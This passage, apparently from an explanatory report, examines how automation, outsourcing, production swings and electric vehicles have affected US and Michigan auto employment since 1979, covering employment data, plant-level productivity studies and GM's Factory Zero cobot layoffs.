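# Automation and jobs in the US auto industry since the 1980s, with the case of Michigan and Detroit

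## What counts as automation, and how many auto jobs have gone since 1980?

The US auto industry, which makes cars and trucks, their bodies and their parts, employed 965,500 people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automotive Industry* page. The industry grew up in and around Detroit, Michigan, home of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler (now part of Stellantis), known as the Detroit Three. Foreign carmakers and suppliers have since opened US plants, known as transplants, mostly outside Michigan. Since the late 1970s, carmakers have installed robots and other machinery on a large scale. Over the same period, the industry's workforce has shrunk, and Michigan has lost a larger share of its auto jobs than the country as a whole.

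Automation is an obvious possible cause of job losses in the auto industry, because output has held up better than employment, and in some periods far better. Bluestone, Gordon and Schervish (1984), in *The unemployment and reemployment experiences of Michigan auto workers*, found that seven carmakers with American plants were producing at a rate of 12 million units a year in January and February 1984, close to the record of 1978, with 560,000 hourly workers, 170,000 fewer than the industry had employed in 1978. Robots could explain such a gap, but so could buying seats from an outside firm, a better-organised assembly line, or long overtime. A plant can also lose all its jobs for reasons that have little to do with machines, such as customers switching to imported cars or the company building its next model in another state or in Mexico.

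People who argue over these causes often mean different things by automation, and they often count different jobs.

### Robots, other machines and other ways to save labour

An industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose machine, such as a welding or painting arm. A self-feeding press that only stamps door panels is not a robot, even if it replaced a dozen people, because it cannot be reprogrammed for other jobs. Process automation is a broader term for any machinery or software that takes over production steps from workers. Counting only robots therefore misses part of the automation in a car plant, possibly a large part.

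Lean production is Toyota's way of organising work, using teams, little stock and constant small improvements. It saves labour without necessarily adding machines. Ford also saved money by reorganising work. In 2006 it negotiated more than 30 plant agreements on work rules with the United Auto Workers, the industry's main union, and the Economic Policy Institute's *The Decline and Resurgence of the U.S. Auto Industry* puts the resulting efficiency gains at over $500 million. Such agreements change who does which task and when. Like robots, they raise labour productivity (output per worker or per hour), so a rise in productivity alone is poor evidence of automation.

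A commuting zone is a group of counties within which most people both live and work. Researchers treat it as a local labour market because a plant closure in one county puts people out of work in the next. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) that has no job. The employment-to-population ratio is the share of all adults who have a job. In August 2026 the national unemployment rate was 4.1 percent, and 59.1 percent of adults had a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

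The unemployment rate and the employment-to-population ratio can diverge after a plant closes. Government statisticians generally don't count people as unemployed if they haven't looked for work in the past four weeks or couldn't have started a job. In August 2026, some 5.7 million Americans wanted a job but were left out of the count for those reasons. When a former welder stops looking for work, the unemployment rate falls but the employment-to-population ratio doesn't change. The unemployment rate also falls when jobless people move away. Both effects matter in Michigan because the state has lost so much industry.

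### Which jobs belong to the industry

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which divides auto manufacturing into three industries within transportation equipment: vehicle assembly (code 3361), vehicle bodies and trailers (3362) and vehicle parts (3363). In September 2026 assembly plants employed 298,800 people, body and trailer makers 151,800 and parts makers 514,000, more than half of the total. These figures include foreign-owned plants in the US, because the agency does not separate plants by the nationality of their owners. They exclude dealers and repair shops, which together employ about three million people.

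For Michigan, the same agency publishes separate monthly figures for assembly and for parts, but not for bodies and trailers. The omission is small. Assembly and parts together had 315,000 jobs in 2000, while the state's whole transportation equipment industry, including aircraft and boats, had 336,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees* series. Bodies and trailers therefore had at most 21,000 jobs that year, and at most 18,000 in 2025.

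A harder problem is that payroll surveys assign workers to the industry of the firm that pays them. A temporary worker who fits dashboards in a car plant but is paid by a staffing agency counts as a business-services worker. When a carmaker hands its cleaning to a contractor, the cleaners no longer count as auto workers, though they still clean the same plant. *Where are all the jobs*, from the Mackinac Center, counts 53,000 people in Michigan in the category that includes them, "services to buildings and dwellings", but the category does not show how many work in car plants. When a carmaker sells its seat shop to a supplier, the jobs move from assembly to parts. Even when no machine has replaced a worker, each of these changes makes carmakers look more productive, and the first two also make the auto industry look smaller.

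Head offices and laboratories raise the same difficulty. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, notes another 72,000 people in the state who work in "management of companies and enterprises", a category outside manufacturing. Household surveys avoid this problem by asking people what industry they work in. The Chicago Fed's *Michigan Automotive, More Than Production* used such a survey and found 262,000 auto workers in Michigan in 2012. Payroll data for assembly and parts give 137,500 for that year, just over half as many. The Chicago Fed economists also found that 46 percent of the state's auto workers had office or research jobs. Excluding them leaves about 141,000, close to the payroll figure. The match is partly luck, since factories have offices too, but it suggests that many of the workers missing from the payroll count are in head offices and laboratories. Comparing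 an earlier household count with a later payroll count would therefore show a collapse in jobs that never happened.

The number of auto jobs also depends on which industry codes are used. NAICS replaced an older scheme, the Standard Industrial Classification, in 1997, and agencies moved their figures over in the following years. *Full-time and part-time employees*, a yearly series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, starts in 1998 on the new codes. An older Bureau series of the same name ends in 2000 on the old ones. The official count for 2000 is therefore 1,019,000 auto jobs on the old codes and 1,310,000 on the new. The new count is 291,000 higher partly because the old scheme put stamped car-body panels under fabricated metal, while the new one puts them under auto parts. Stamping plants had 114,100 workers in 1998.

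This break makes it misleading to compare the two ends of a long series. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time equivalent employees*, which adds part-timers together into full-time jobs, shows 994,000 in 1979, and the current version shows 977,000 in 2024. The difference is less than 2 percent over 45 years, but most of that apparent stability comes from the new codes.

### The count since 1979

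From 1998 to 2000, when the old and new codes overlap, the new codes gave about 28 percent more jobs. Scaling up the earlier figures by that proportion gives a rough series on today's definition, which the table below uses for the years before 2000. For 1979 and 1982, a further correction of about 1 percent converts full-time equivalents into jobs. From 2000 the national figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, except the October 2026 figure, which comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The Michigan column adds the BLS *All Employees* series for assembly plants to the matching BLS series for parts plants.

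| Year | US auto jobs (thousands) | Michigan assembly and parts jobs (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | about 1,290 (estimate) | no comparable count |
| 1982 | about 910 (estimate) | no comparable count |
| 1989 | about 1,090 (estimate) | 282.3 (in 1990) |
| 2000 | 1,310 | 315.0 |
| 2007 | 990 | 178.9 |
| 2009 | 667 | 108.5 |
| Peak of the recovery | 1,009 (in 2023) | 175.9 (in 2018) |
| October 2026 | 965.5 | 158.2 |

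The estimate for 1979 is uncertain. The ratio between the new-code and old-code figures rose slightly in each of the three years of overlap, and if it had been rising at that pace since 1979, the true figure for that year would be just under 1.2 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment in motor vehicle assembly and supplier industries, 1979-98* uses a separate set of payroll figures, which keep to the old codes throughout and include stamping plants. It gives 1,021,700 jobs in 1979, 873,000 in 1989 and 1,002,700 in 1998. It has no figure for 1982, but gives 775,300 for 1983. By both measures, the industry was about as large at the end of the 1990s as it had been in 1979.

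The US has therefore lost between 18 and 25 percent of its auto jobs since 1979, and the entire loss came after 2000.

The size of the job loss depends heavily on the starting year. The industry was already in a deep slump in 1980, with about 1,030,000 jobs under today's industry codes, so the loss measured from that year is only about 6 percent. Measured from 1982, employment has grown. Starting in 1979 or 2000 shows a larger fall, so a writer can use accurate figures and still play the loss up or down through the choice of year.

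Michigan's official series on the current codes begins in 1990, and only scattered estimates exist for earlier years. The highest is 471,909 jobs in 1978, from *Michigan has 37% of the auto jobs it had at its peak*, an article in the Mackinac Center's news service, Michigan Capitol Confidential. The article does not name the data behind the number. The Chicago Fed's household figures average 413,000 for 1970 to 2005. Kurt Gorwitz, vice president for research at an East Lansing consultancy, addressed the state's policymakers at the bottom of the slump in *Michigan's Emerging Work Force* (Gorwitz 1983). He estimated that the state had permanently lost 150,000 to 200,000 auto-related jobs and expected employment to settle at around 300,000.

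These numbers are roughly consistent. Subtracting Gorwitz's figure for job losses from the 1978 peak leaves between about 270,000 and 320,000 jobs, which is also where the official series starts in 1990. But the 1978 figure probably includes office and engineering staff whom the newer codes put elsewhere, so the often-repeated fall of 63 percent from that peak is likely too large. The fall from 2000 to October 2026 is more reliable because the definition stays the same. Over that period, Michigan lost 156,800 of its 315,000 jobs, or about half, while the country as a whole lost 26 percent.

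### Two slumps, and the fall between them

Auto employment rises and falls with car sales, which fluctuate more than most of the economy because households can delay replacing a car. The industry has been through two severe slumps since the late 1970s. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, describes them as the steepest declines in vehicle sales in half a century.

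The first began with the Iranian revolution in January 1979. Iran's oil exports fell, petrol prices rose sharply and the American economy went into recession. People who still wanted a car looked for a small one, and sales of Toyota, Datsun (now Nissan) and Honda rose from 1.1 million in 1978 to 1.4 million in 1982. Over the same years, Ford's car sales fell by 47 percent and its hourly workforce by 46 percent, or about 100,000 jobs. Bluestone and his co-authors report that employment in the whole industry fell from 1.06 million in December 1978 to 646,000 in November 1982, when more than a third of the workforce was on indefinite layoff. In Michigan alone, the Detroit Three laid off 112,510 people indefinitely or permanently between 1979 and 1982.

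Many of the lost jobs slowly came back. Under the old industry codes, full-time-equivalent employment fell by 298,000 between 1978 and 1982 and had regained 170,000 by 1985. It then stalled and did not pass its 1979 level until 1999. *Shifts in auto industry employment, 1979-98* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1999) reports that parts makers have employed more people than assembly plants since 1987. Assembly employment fell from 463,000 in 1979 to 341,800 in 1998, while parts employment rose from 441,100 to 546,800. The slump was cyclical for the industry as a whole but much closer to permanent for assembly plants. These totals do not show how many assembly jobs were lost to automation and how many to outsourcing.

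The slump of 2007-09 came with the financial crisis, when credit for car buyers became scarce. The Detroit Three were already in trouble, and Ford lost over $12 billion in 2006 as sales and market share declined. General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009. National auto employment fell by about a third, from 990,000 in 2007 to 667,000 in 2009, while Michigan lost 39 percent of its auto jobs.

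By 2018 the US auto industry had 1,002,000 jobs, slightly more than before the crash, and Michigan had 175,900, slightly fewer. The recovery helps distinguish a bad business cycle from a lasting decline, because it restored almost exactly the number of jobs lost in the slump but none of those lost earlier. Between 2000 and 2007 the country had lost 320,000 auto jobs and Michigan 136,000. Those losses account for about nine-tenths of the national decline between 2000 and today, and for almost as much of Michigan's.

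This split depends on the date chosen for the start of the slump. If 2005 was the last normal year, the lasting fall before the slump shrinks to 214,000 jobs, and the recovery left auto employment 87,000 jobs below its pre-slump level. The year 2000 was also a high point, and a mild recession followed in 2001. Even so, most of the jobs that never returned had gone before the banks failed, when Americans were still buying plenty of cars, so any explanation of the lasting loss has to account for the early 2000s.

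Auto employment has since fallen again, but by less. National auto employment is down about 4 percent from its 2023 peak, and Michigan's is down 10 percent from its 2018 peak. Since 2018, employment at the state's assembly plants has risen from 40,200 to 47,200, while its parts plants have lost almost 25,000 jobs.

### Numbers that circulate in the debate

Advocates on all sides quote auto employment figures, and most of the important ones for Michigan agree with the official data. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan's Auto Industry Matters Less to the State Workforce* reports that manufacturers cut two-thirds of the state's auto jobs between 2000 and 2009, and the payroll data show a 66 percent drop. The article also reports that employment recovered to 55 percent of its 2000 level, which is correct for 2017 to 2019. Its figure of one Michigan job in 25 is out of date. The *Michigan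 Dashboard Q1 2026* (2026), from the state's economic development agency, the MEDC, puts auto jobs at 3.5 percent of non-farm employment in February 2026, or about one in 29.

The headline of Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan's auto industry boondoggle* misleadingly links billions in auto subsidies to 287,000 lost jobs. That number is correct for all Michigan manufacturing between December 1999 and January 2025, including furniture and chemicals. Auto plants account for a little over half of the losses.

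The Mackinac Center has also published conflicting figures on when Michigan's auto employment peaked. *Where are all the jobs* puts the peak in 2000 and rejects the idea of an earlier golden age. *Michigan adds jobs as auto employment plummets* gives the 175,745 auto jobs in 2021 as 37.2 percent of the peak, which implies a peak of about 472,000 and so points to 1978. The official series starts in 1990 and is highest in 2000, but the limited evidence from the 1970s suggests that employment was higher in 1978.

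The Economic Policy Institute's claim that one American job in 22 depends on the auto industry covers what the institute calls the industry's extended footprint. Vehicle and parts manufacturing directly employs roughly one in 170 employed Americans. Broad definitions can be useful for planning retraining, and *Michigan's Automotive Workforce Transition* (2026) uses one when it estimates what share of each of 38 Michigan industries really depends on cars. But they cannot serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of robots on factory work. The institute also cites a gain of 256,000 manufacturing jobs between June 2009 and July 2014. Annual averages show a gain of 204,000, and a difference of about that size is to be expected because the institute's count starts in the worst month of the slump.

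### Vehicles against jobs

The comparison between early 1984 and the 1978 peak is one of the clearest, because the industry's output was nearly the same. Carmakers needed 23 percent fewer hourly workers to produce it. Bluestone and his co-authors expected at least 150,000 members of the 1978 workforce to be permanently displaced even if the economy recovered fully. They attributed this to technological innovation, outsourcing and other ways of cutting labour costs, but did not try to divide the loss among these causes. They also noted that limits on Japanese car exports had partly supported production, helping to reduce the import share from 30 to 23.6 percent in a year.

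A count of workers also doesn't measure how long they work. Carmakers coming out of a slump often add overtime instead of hiring, which raises output per worker more than output per hour. In the year to October 2026, for example, the average week of production workers in the industry rose 7 percent, from 42.8 to 46 hours, while the number of jobs rose 1 percent.

*Michigan's Auto Industry Matters Less to the State Workforce* says that the state's vehicle production "by one measurement" was nearly the same as 20 years before, with far fewer workers. It does not name the measurement, but it reports that vehicle and parts making produced 7.4 percent of the state's economic output in 2000 and 7.2 percent at the time of writing. These shares are weak evidence about labour per vehicle because they measure value, and a plant that switches from small cars to expensive pickup trucks can keep its share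 of the economy while building fewer vehicles.

Nationally, the gap between the declines in auto employment and production since 2000 is narrower than the popular account suggests. American plants built nearly 13 million cars and trucks in 2000 and between 10 and 11 million in 2024, a drop of roughly a sixth, while employment fell by about a quarter. Vehicles have become larger and more complicated, so a simple count understates what the industry produces. Still, a good part of the job loss since 2000 accompanied the fall in production, and only the remainder can reflect less labour per vehicle.

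The loss is also very uneven within the industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Manufacturing* series for vehicle assembly shows 292,300 jobs in 2000, 146,900 in 2009 and 298,400 in 2024, so assembly plants have regained all the jobs they lost after 2000. Over the same period, the rest of the industry, chiefly parts makers, went from about 1,018,000 jobs to 691,000. At least for this century, these figures do not fit well with the common picture of robot arms on the assembly line emptying the car plant, although parts makers automate too. Michigan's assembly plants recovered only some of their jobs, with 87,500 workers in 2000, 26,700 in 2009 and 48,300 in 2024. Michigan Future's *Detailing the failure of Michigan's motor vehicle factory strategy* (2022) finds that the state's share of national assembly jobs halved between 1990 and 2021.

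## What happens to jobs inside a car plant when robots arrive?

American assembly plants had slightly more workers in 2024 than in 2000, although carmakers kept installing robots in them. Robots do only some of the work in a car plant. The size of the workforce also depends on how many vehicles the plant builds and how much of each vehicle arrives ready-made from suppliers.

### From the stamping press to the end of the line

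A car passes through up to four areas: stamping, body welding, painting and final assembly. In stamping, presses shape sheet steel into doors, roofs and other panels. Machines have always done the shaping, but people fed sheets into the press, carried half-formed panels to the next one and stacked the finished parts. Conveyors and mechanical transfer arms took over much of this handling, often without any robot. Workers still change the dies (the blocks that shape the metal), repair the presses and look for flaws.

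Body welding suits robots better than any other job in the plant. A car body needs several thousand spot welds, in the same places on every body of a given model. Steel panels are rigid, so clamps can hold them exactly where the robot is programmed to weld. The job was tiring and unpleasant for people, who handled heavy welding guns amid flying sparks. GM installed the first industrial robot, a Unimate, at a New Jersey plant in 1961 to lift hot metal castings. Around 1970, it began using Unimates for spot welding at Lordstown, Ohio.

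Carmakers automated painting next, mostly in the 1980s. The work suited robots because a spray gun takes the same path over every car body, and the fumes were another reason to keep people out of the booth. Workers kept related jobs such as sealing seams, sanding and repairing blemishes.

Final assembly, where workers fit the wiring, carpets, dashboard, glass and seats, usually while the car is moving, is much harder to automate. Wires and carpets bend, and the next car on the line may have different equipment. The *Survey on embodied AI for industry* identifies the unpredictable contact between two parts as one of the main technical problems. A person can feel that a plug has not clicked into place and push again, while a conventional robot repeats its programmed movement whether or not the plug is in.

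The best early measurements of automation come from a 1989 survey of assembly plants around the world by the International Motor Vehicle Program, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports that American-owned plants in North America had automated about 76 percent of welding steps and 34 percent of painting steps, but only about 1 percent of assembly steps. Plants in Japan had automated more of their welding and painting, but also less than 2 percent of assembly.

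Most people in an assembly plant work in final assembly, so a carmaker can automate nearly the whole body shop and still need thousands of workers. Hyundai's new electric-vehicle factory in Georgia uses more than 1,000 robots and automated guided vehicles, and will have more than 8,000 employees when fully staffed, according to the Miami Herald's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future*. Tesla tried to automate more when it launched its Model 3 in 2017. After months of production delays, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation" had been a mistake and that people were underrated.

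Carmakers are using robots for more assembly tasks. BMW, Audi and Ford use collaborative robots, or cobots, to fit door panels, tighten bolts and roll on seals. Cobots work beside people without a safety cage, so a carmaker can add one at a single station on an existing line. Ford is also redesigning the assembly line at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, where it is spending $2 billion. Three smaller lines will feed the main one, sparing workers many awkward movements that are also difficult for robots.

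### GM's expensive decade

Roger Smith, who became chairman of GM in 1981, thought machines could close the company's cost gap with Japanese carmakers. In 1982 GM set up a joint venture with the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, and the venture became one of the largest robot suppliers in the US. Estimates of GM's spending in the Smith years run from about $40 billion to $90 billion. The estimates cover different years and generally include new models and ordinary factory construction, so none of them measures spending on automation alone.

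GM built an axle plant in Saginaw, Michigan, that it presented as a "factory of the future". It planned for robots and computer-controlled machines to make parts with hardly anyone on the floor. The equipment was expensive and hard to keep running, and GM gave up on the plant in the early 1990s.

The Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant was a much bigger test. GM opened it in 1985 with about 260 robots for welding, painting and assembly, after the two cities cleared a neighbourhood known as Poletown to make room for it. Accounts from the time describe robots spraying paint on each other instead of the cars. Amal Nag reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 1986 that the plant was building roughly half the 60 cars an hour GM had planned. GM had introduced a new building, new models and several kinds of untested machinery at once, so when the line stopped, technicians first had to work out which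 of them was at fault.

The early failures could at first raise labour per car in a heavily automated plant. Each breakdown left assembly workers idle but still on the payroll, and GM needed extra technicians and repair staff to get the line moving again. GM's engineers eventually got the machinery to work reliably, and Detroit-Hamtramck went on building petrol cars until early 2020, by which time its robots were standard body-shop equipment.

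### Saving labour without many robots

While GM was preparing Hamtramck, it was also taking part in a very different experiment in Fremont, California, where it had closed a plant in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. Toyota and GM reopened the plant in 1984 as a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI). Toyota ran it, and about 85 percent of the first workers had worked there for GM before it closed.

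Toyota cut more than 80 job classifications to a handful so that workers could help each other or switch tasks. Small teams wrote down the best way to do each job and kept revising it. Anyone could pull a cord to stop the line when something went wrong, so fewer cars needed repair at the end. Parts arrived in small batches, which reduced the time workers spent moving and storing them.

Womack and colleagues compared NUMMI with two other plants on the same standard set of tasks:

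| Plant | Year | Labour hours per car |
|---|---|---|
| GM, Framingham, Massachusetts | 1986 | 31 |
| NUMMI, Fremont, California | 1987 | 19 |
| Toyota, Takaoka, Japan | 1986 | 16 |

NUMMI needed almost 40 percent less labour than Framingham, with no great advantage in robots. The comparison somewhat overstates what reorganisation alone achieved, because NUMMI also had some new equipment, chose its workers carefully and built a small car that Toyota had designed to be easy to assemble. The researchers adjusted for the car's size and options, but the difference in hours still includes labour saved by the easier design.

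Womack and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger survey. They estimated that automation accounted for about a third of the difference between plants in hours per vehicle. The most efficient plant, in Japan, had automated 34 percent of its steps. A European plant had automated 48 percent, more than any other, but needed 70 percent more labour than the Japanese plant for the same work.

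Although NUMMI was efficient, GM pulled out after the 2008-09 recession and the plant closed in 2010, directly eliminating 4,700 jobs.

### How far have labour hours fallen?

Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University in Detroit, estimates that labour hours per vehicle have fallen by roughly 50 to 70 percent since the 1980s, according to Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant Where It Just Laid Off* (2026). The estimate depends on which workers' hours are counted.

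In the MIT survey, American-owned plants in North America averaged 25.1 hours per vehicle in 1989, compared with 21.2 at Japanese-owned plants there and 16.8 at plants in Japan. These figures cover only the standard tasks. The Harbour Report, an annual study that carmakers long used to compare their factories, published a broader measure that added stamping, engines and transmissions. In its 2008 edition, Chrysler and Toyota both averaged about 30.4 hours per vehicle, and Ford was the slowest of six large carmakers at 33.9. The Detroit Three had almost caught up with their Japanese competitors by then, but the difference between the two studies' figures doesn't show a trend because they cover different work.

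The table below covers the whole period with a cruder measure, the employment counts from the previous section divided by the number of vehicles built in the US, which was about 11.5 million in 1979 and 12 million in 1998. The first two rows use the old industry codes and the last two use the new ones, so only figures within each pair are comparable.

| Year | Assembly workers per 1,000 vehicles | All auto workers, including parts, per 1,000 vehicles |
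|---|---|---|
| 1979 (old codes) | 40 | 89 |
| 1998 (old codes) | 28 | 84 |
| 2000 (new codes) | 23 | 102 |
| 2024 (new codes) | 27-30 | 90-99 |

Between 1979 and 1998, the number of workers per vehicle fell by about 30 percent in assembly plants, but by only 6 percent when parts and stamping plants are included. The most likely reason for the difference is outsourcing, which moved work on seats, dashboards and other subassemblies to suppliers. The 6 percent figure understates the gain in efficiency, because 1998 cars had more electronics than 1979 cars, as well as airbags and many other additional parts. It also doesn't account for changes in working hours or for parts made for repair shops and foreign factories.

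Weng, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Higher labor intensity in US automotive assembly plants after transitioning to electric*, found that the national figure for assembly plants fell after 2000 to 17 workers per 1,000 vehicles in 2015, then climbed to 28 in 2021. They attribute the part of the rise that came before electric cars were common to a shift towards larger vehicles. A shortage of computer chips also raised the 2021 figure, because it held down production while many workers stayed on the payroll, but the 2024 figure is about as high. Together, the falls of 1979-98 and 2000-15 amount to a drop of just under half, close to the lower end of Masters' range, but most of that drop has since reversed. A 70 percent fall is only plausible for a fixed list of tasks on a car of unchanged size and equipment.

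Simpler designs save labour too. When GM compared its plant in Fairfax, Kansas, with a more productive but less automated Ford plant in Atlanta, it traced 41 percent of the productivity gap to Ford's car being easier to build, Womack and colleagues report. Ford's front bumper had about 10 parts and GM's about 100. Design and automation also overlap, because engineers often remove parts or straighten an awkward joint so that a robot can do the job. If the hours then fall, no accounting method can separate the labour saved by the robot from the labour saved by the redesign.

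Neither the MIT measure nor a plain count of workers per vehicle isolates the effect of robots. The MIT measure adjusts for outsourcing and vehicle size by holding the tasks constant, but it still reflects other machinery, better organisation and simpler design as well as robots. The plain count also reflects outsourcing and changes in the vehicles themselves.

### How many robots the industry has

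The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body, publishes the standard counts of robot installations. The US auto industry installed 13,600 robots in 2024, 11 percent more than in 2023 and 40 percent of the national total, according to IFR (2025). IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 13,500 for 2025. Installations across all US industries grew to almost 38,500 that year, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), so the auto share fell to about 35 percent. Food producers and other newer customers accounted for much of the growth.

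Robot density is the number of robots in use per 10,000 employees. *US Robot Density In Car Industry Ranks 7th Worldwide*, published by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in early 2021, put it at 1,287 in the US auto industry. The IFR's *One million robots work in car industry worldwide* gives 1,457 for 2021, or about one robot for every seven employees. Germany had 1,500 and South Korea had 2,867. The IFR figure for all US manufacturing is only 307.

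With 900,000 to a million auto workers, a density of 1,457 robots per 10,000 workers implies roughly 130,000 to 145,000 robots. The federation assumes that a robot lasts about 12 years, so the industry would need about 11,000 to 12,000 new ones a year to replace those wearing out. On this rough estimate, most of the 13,500 robots installed in 2025 replaced older robots, and few took over work from people. A small cobot and a large welding arm each count as one robot in these figures.

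Another weakness of density as a measure of automation is that it rises when a plant lays people off, even if the plant buys no robots, because the number of employees is in the denominator. Using a rise in density to explain job losses can therefore be partly circular.

### Do electric cars need fewer workers?

An electric car has no engine, exhaust system or conventional gearbox. Since at least 2017, carmakers, unions and analysts have repeated the claim that it needs 30 percent fewer assembly workers. Weng and colleagues tested this claim using data from American plants that had switched completely from petrol to electric cars. They found three in counties with no other assembly plant, so that county employment figures would describe that plant alone. For each plant, they divided the average number of workers in a year by the number of vehicles built, and compared the most productive petrol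 year with the most productive electric year.

| Plant | Petrol: workers and vehicles | Electric: workers and vehicles | Workers per 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont, California (NUMMI, then Tesla) | 6,700 and 429,000 (2006) | 16,700 and 364,000 (2019) | 16 to 46 |
| Orion, Michigan (GM) | 2,600 and 159,000 (2013) | 1,200 and 42,000 (2022) | 17 to 31 |
| Normal, Illinois (Mitsubishi, then Rivian) | 1,300 and 69,000 (2014) | 5,500 and 18,000 (2022) | 18 to 316 |

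Labour per vehicle rose at all three plants. Rivian's figure is weak evidence about electric cars in general, because the company had only just started production and had hired most of its workers before it could build many trucks. Tesla's is stronger evidence because the company had been making electric cars in Fremont for a decade. Between 2019 and 2022 it still averaged 51 workers per 1,000 vehicles, more than three times NUMMI's best figure.

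Part of Tesla's high figure comes from work that other carmakers do elsewhere. Tesla designs and makes many components itself, including seats, and keeps engineers at the factory. Counting only production workers, Weng and colleagues estimate that Fremont would still have needed over 30 workers per 1,000 vehicles in 2021. Expensive models also take more labour. The first mass-produced Tesla and Rivian vehicles sold for more than $80,000, compared with a median of $28,000 for the petrol vehicles the same plants used to build.

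Orion is the fairest comparison, because the owner stayed the same and the Chevrolet Bolt sold for about as much as the petrol cars built there before it. Labour per vehicle nearly doubled at Orion, but it rose by a similar amount across the country, where most plants were still building petrol cars. This suggests that switching to electric cars made little difference to assembly labour. The plant still lost more than half its jobs, because GM built about 74 percent fewer vehicles there. With the same labour per vehicle as in 2013, the plant would have needed only about 700 people for its 2022 output, so the whole job loss came from lower production.

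Three plants are a small sample, and the employment figures for Normal come from news reports because the government withholds data that would identify a single employer. The study covers only assembly. About 56,000 Americans made engines in 2022, and the switch to electric cars threatens their jobs directly. Battery production would offset some of that loss. At Tesla, Weng and colleagues count one worker making cells and packs for every two assembling cars, though the battery plant is in Nevada and the cars are built in California. They expect assembly plants to take more than 15 years to match the labour needs of petrol cars, if they ever do. That projection applies Tesla's record to the wider industry, although older carmakers buy far more of their parts from suppliers.

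### Robots and layoffs at Factory Zero

GM converted Detroit-Hamtramck to electric vehicles and renamed it Factory Zero. The plant builds electric pickups and SUVs, which have sold poorly. In late March 2026, GM temporarily laid off 1,300 workers there. By mid-June it had installed about 50 cobots, which attach body panels and other parts on the assembly line. Fanuc, GM's partner in the 1980s, made the cobots. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) reported on June 22 that GM had not called back any of the workers.

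GM attributes the layoffs solely to weak electric vehicle sales and denies any connection with the robots, according to Audacy's *GM replaces workers with robots*. Its spokesman, Kevin Kelly, said it was installing cobots across its factories to improve safety and ergonomics while keeping operations "flexible and competitive". James Cotton, president of United Auto Workers Local 22 at the plant, told *Crain's Detroit Business* that the machines were "taking away jobs from people". The union has filed grievances, and Cotton wants GM to bring back some of the more than 1,000 members on indefinite layoff instead of adding robots. He also worries about safety because one of the cobots recently malfunctioned near where people work.

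The numbers support GM's claim that the cobots didn't cause the layoffs. Fifty cobots would each have to replace 26 people to account for 1,300 jobs. If each did the work of one person on two shifts, they would replace about 100. Andrew Bergman, a laid-off worker and union organiser, doesn't blame the cobots for the original layoffs either. He told the Miami Herald that people lost their jobs because GM chose to build "extravagant luxury EVs", and that the company was using the layoffs to install machines "that can take away future work".

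The two sides disagree mainly about how many workers will return. A quiet period is a convenient time to change an assembly line, and a company can make room for robots without dismissing anyone if it doesn't recall laid-off workers. If the cobots do reduce staffing, the effect will appear only when production recovers, and by then it will be easy to mistake for lasting damage from the sales slump.

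Some new equipment replaces little labour. *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City* (Weber, 2026) describes an artificial-intelligence system at Factory Zero that inspects every weld on every body. Workers previously checked four parts per shift by hand, so the system mostly does inspections that nobody did before. Cobots that attach parts, however, take over work that people were already doing.

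GM's staffing records could settle most of the dispute by showing how many people worked at each of the roughly 50 stations before the cobots came and how many work there now at the same line speed. The investment approvals would show whether GM ordered the machines before it planned the layoffs and how much labour it expected them to save. Injury records from the same stations would test the claim about ergonomics. Outsiders could also look at GM plants that received cobots while sales were good. If staffing per vehicle fell there too, weak demand could not be the reason. At Factory Zero, the clearest evidence will be the number of workers GM recalls if it returns to the production rate of early 2026 with the same models.

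## How much of the national job loss goes with productivity, and how much with imports?

Economists start from national totals for sales, trade, output and jobs, because no industry-wide staffing records exist of the kind that could show what robots did at a single plant. Growth accounting splits a change in employment into parts associated with each of these totals, but it does not prove cause. Two studies that used this method, one by staff of the US International Trade Commission (a federal agency) and one from Ball State University in Indiana, found that productivity accounted for more of the job loss than imports did. Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, argues that such figures cannot show that automation destroyed factory jobs.

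### The arithmetic

American plants sell their output either at home or abroad. US consumption includes imported goods, so the value of what American plants ship equals consumption plus exports minus imports. Dividing that by output per worker gives employment:

employment = (consumption + exports − imports) ÷ output per worker

By definition, the number of jobs equals shipments divided by shipments per worker, and shipments equal domestic purchases plus exports minus imports. In 2014, for example, US buyers bought $425 billion worth of vehicles, exports were $73 billion and imports were $191 billion, so American assembly plants shipped $307 billion. Those plants employed 176,001 people, or one for every $1.75 million of shipments, much of which was the cost of parts and materials.

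To study changes over time, Coffin, Khachaturian and Riker (2016), in *Analysis of Employment Changes over Time in the U.S. Motor Vehicle Industry*, remove price changes and turn the identity into growth rates. The growth of a quotient is roughly the growth of the top minus the growth of the bottom, and each item on top counts in proportion to its size:

employment growth ≈ (C/V × growth of C) + (X/V × growth of X) − (M/V × growth of M) − growth of output per worker

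Here C is consumption, X exports, M imports and V total shipments, and the ratios use the previous year's values. With the 2014 figures for vehicles, M/V is 0.62, so a 10 percent rise in imports would cut shipments and jobs by about 6 percent if nothing else changed. C/V is 1.38, which is above 1 because Americans buy more vehicles than American plants make.

The method's weak point is its assumption that nothing else changed. Higher productivity can lower prices and so raise sales, in which case consumption would have been lower without the productivity gains.

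### The Trade Commission figures

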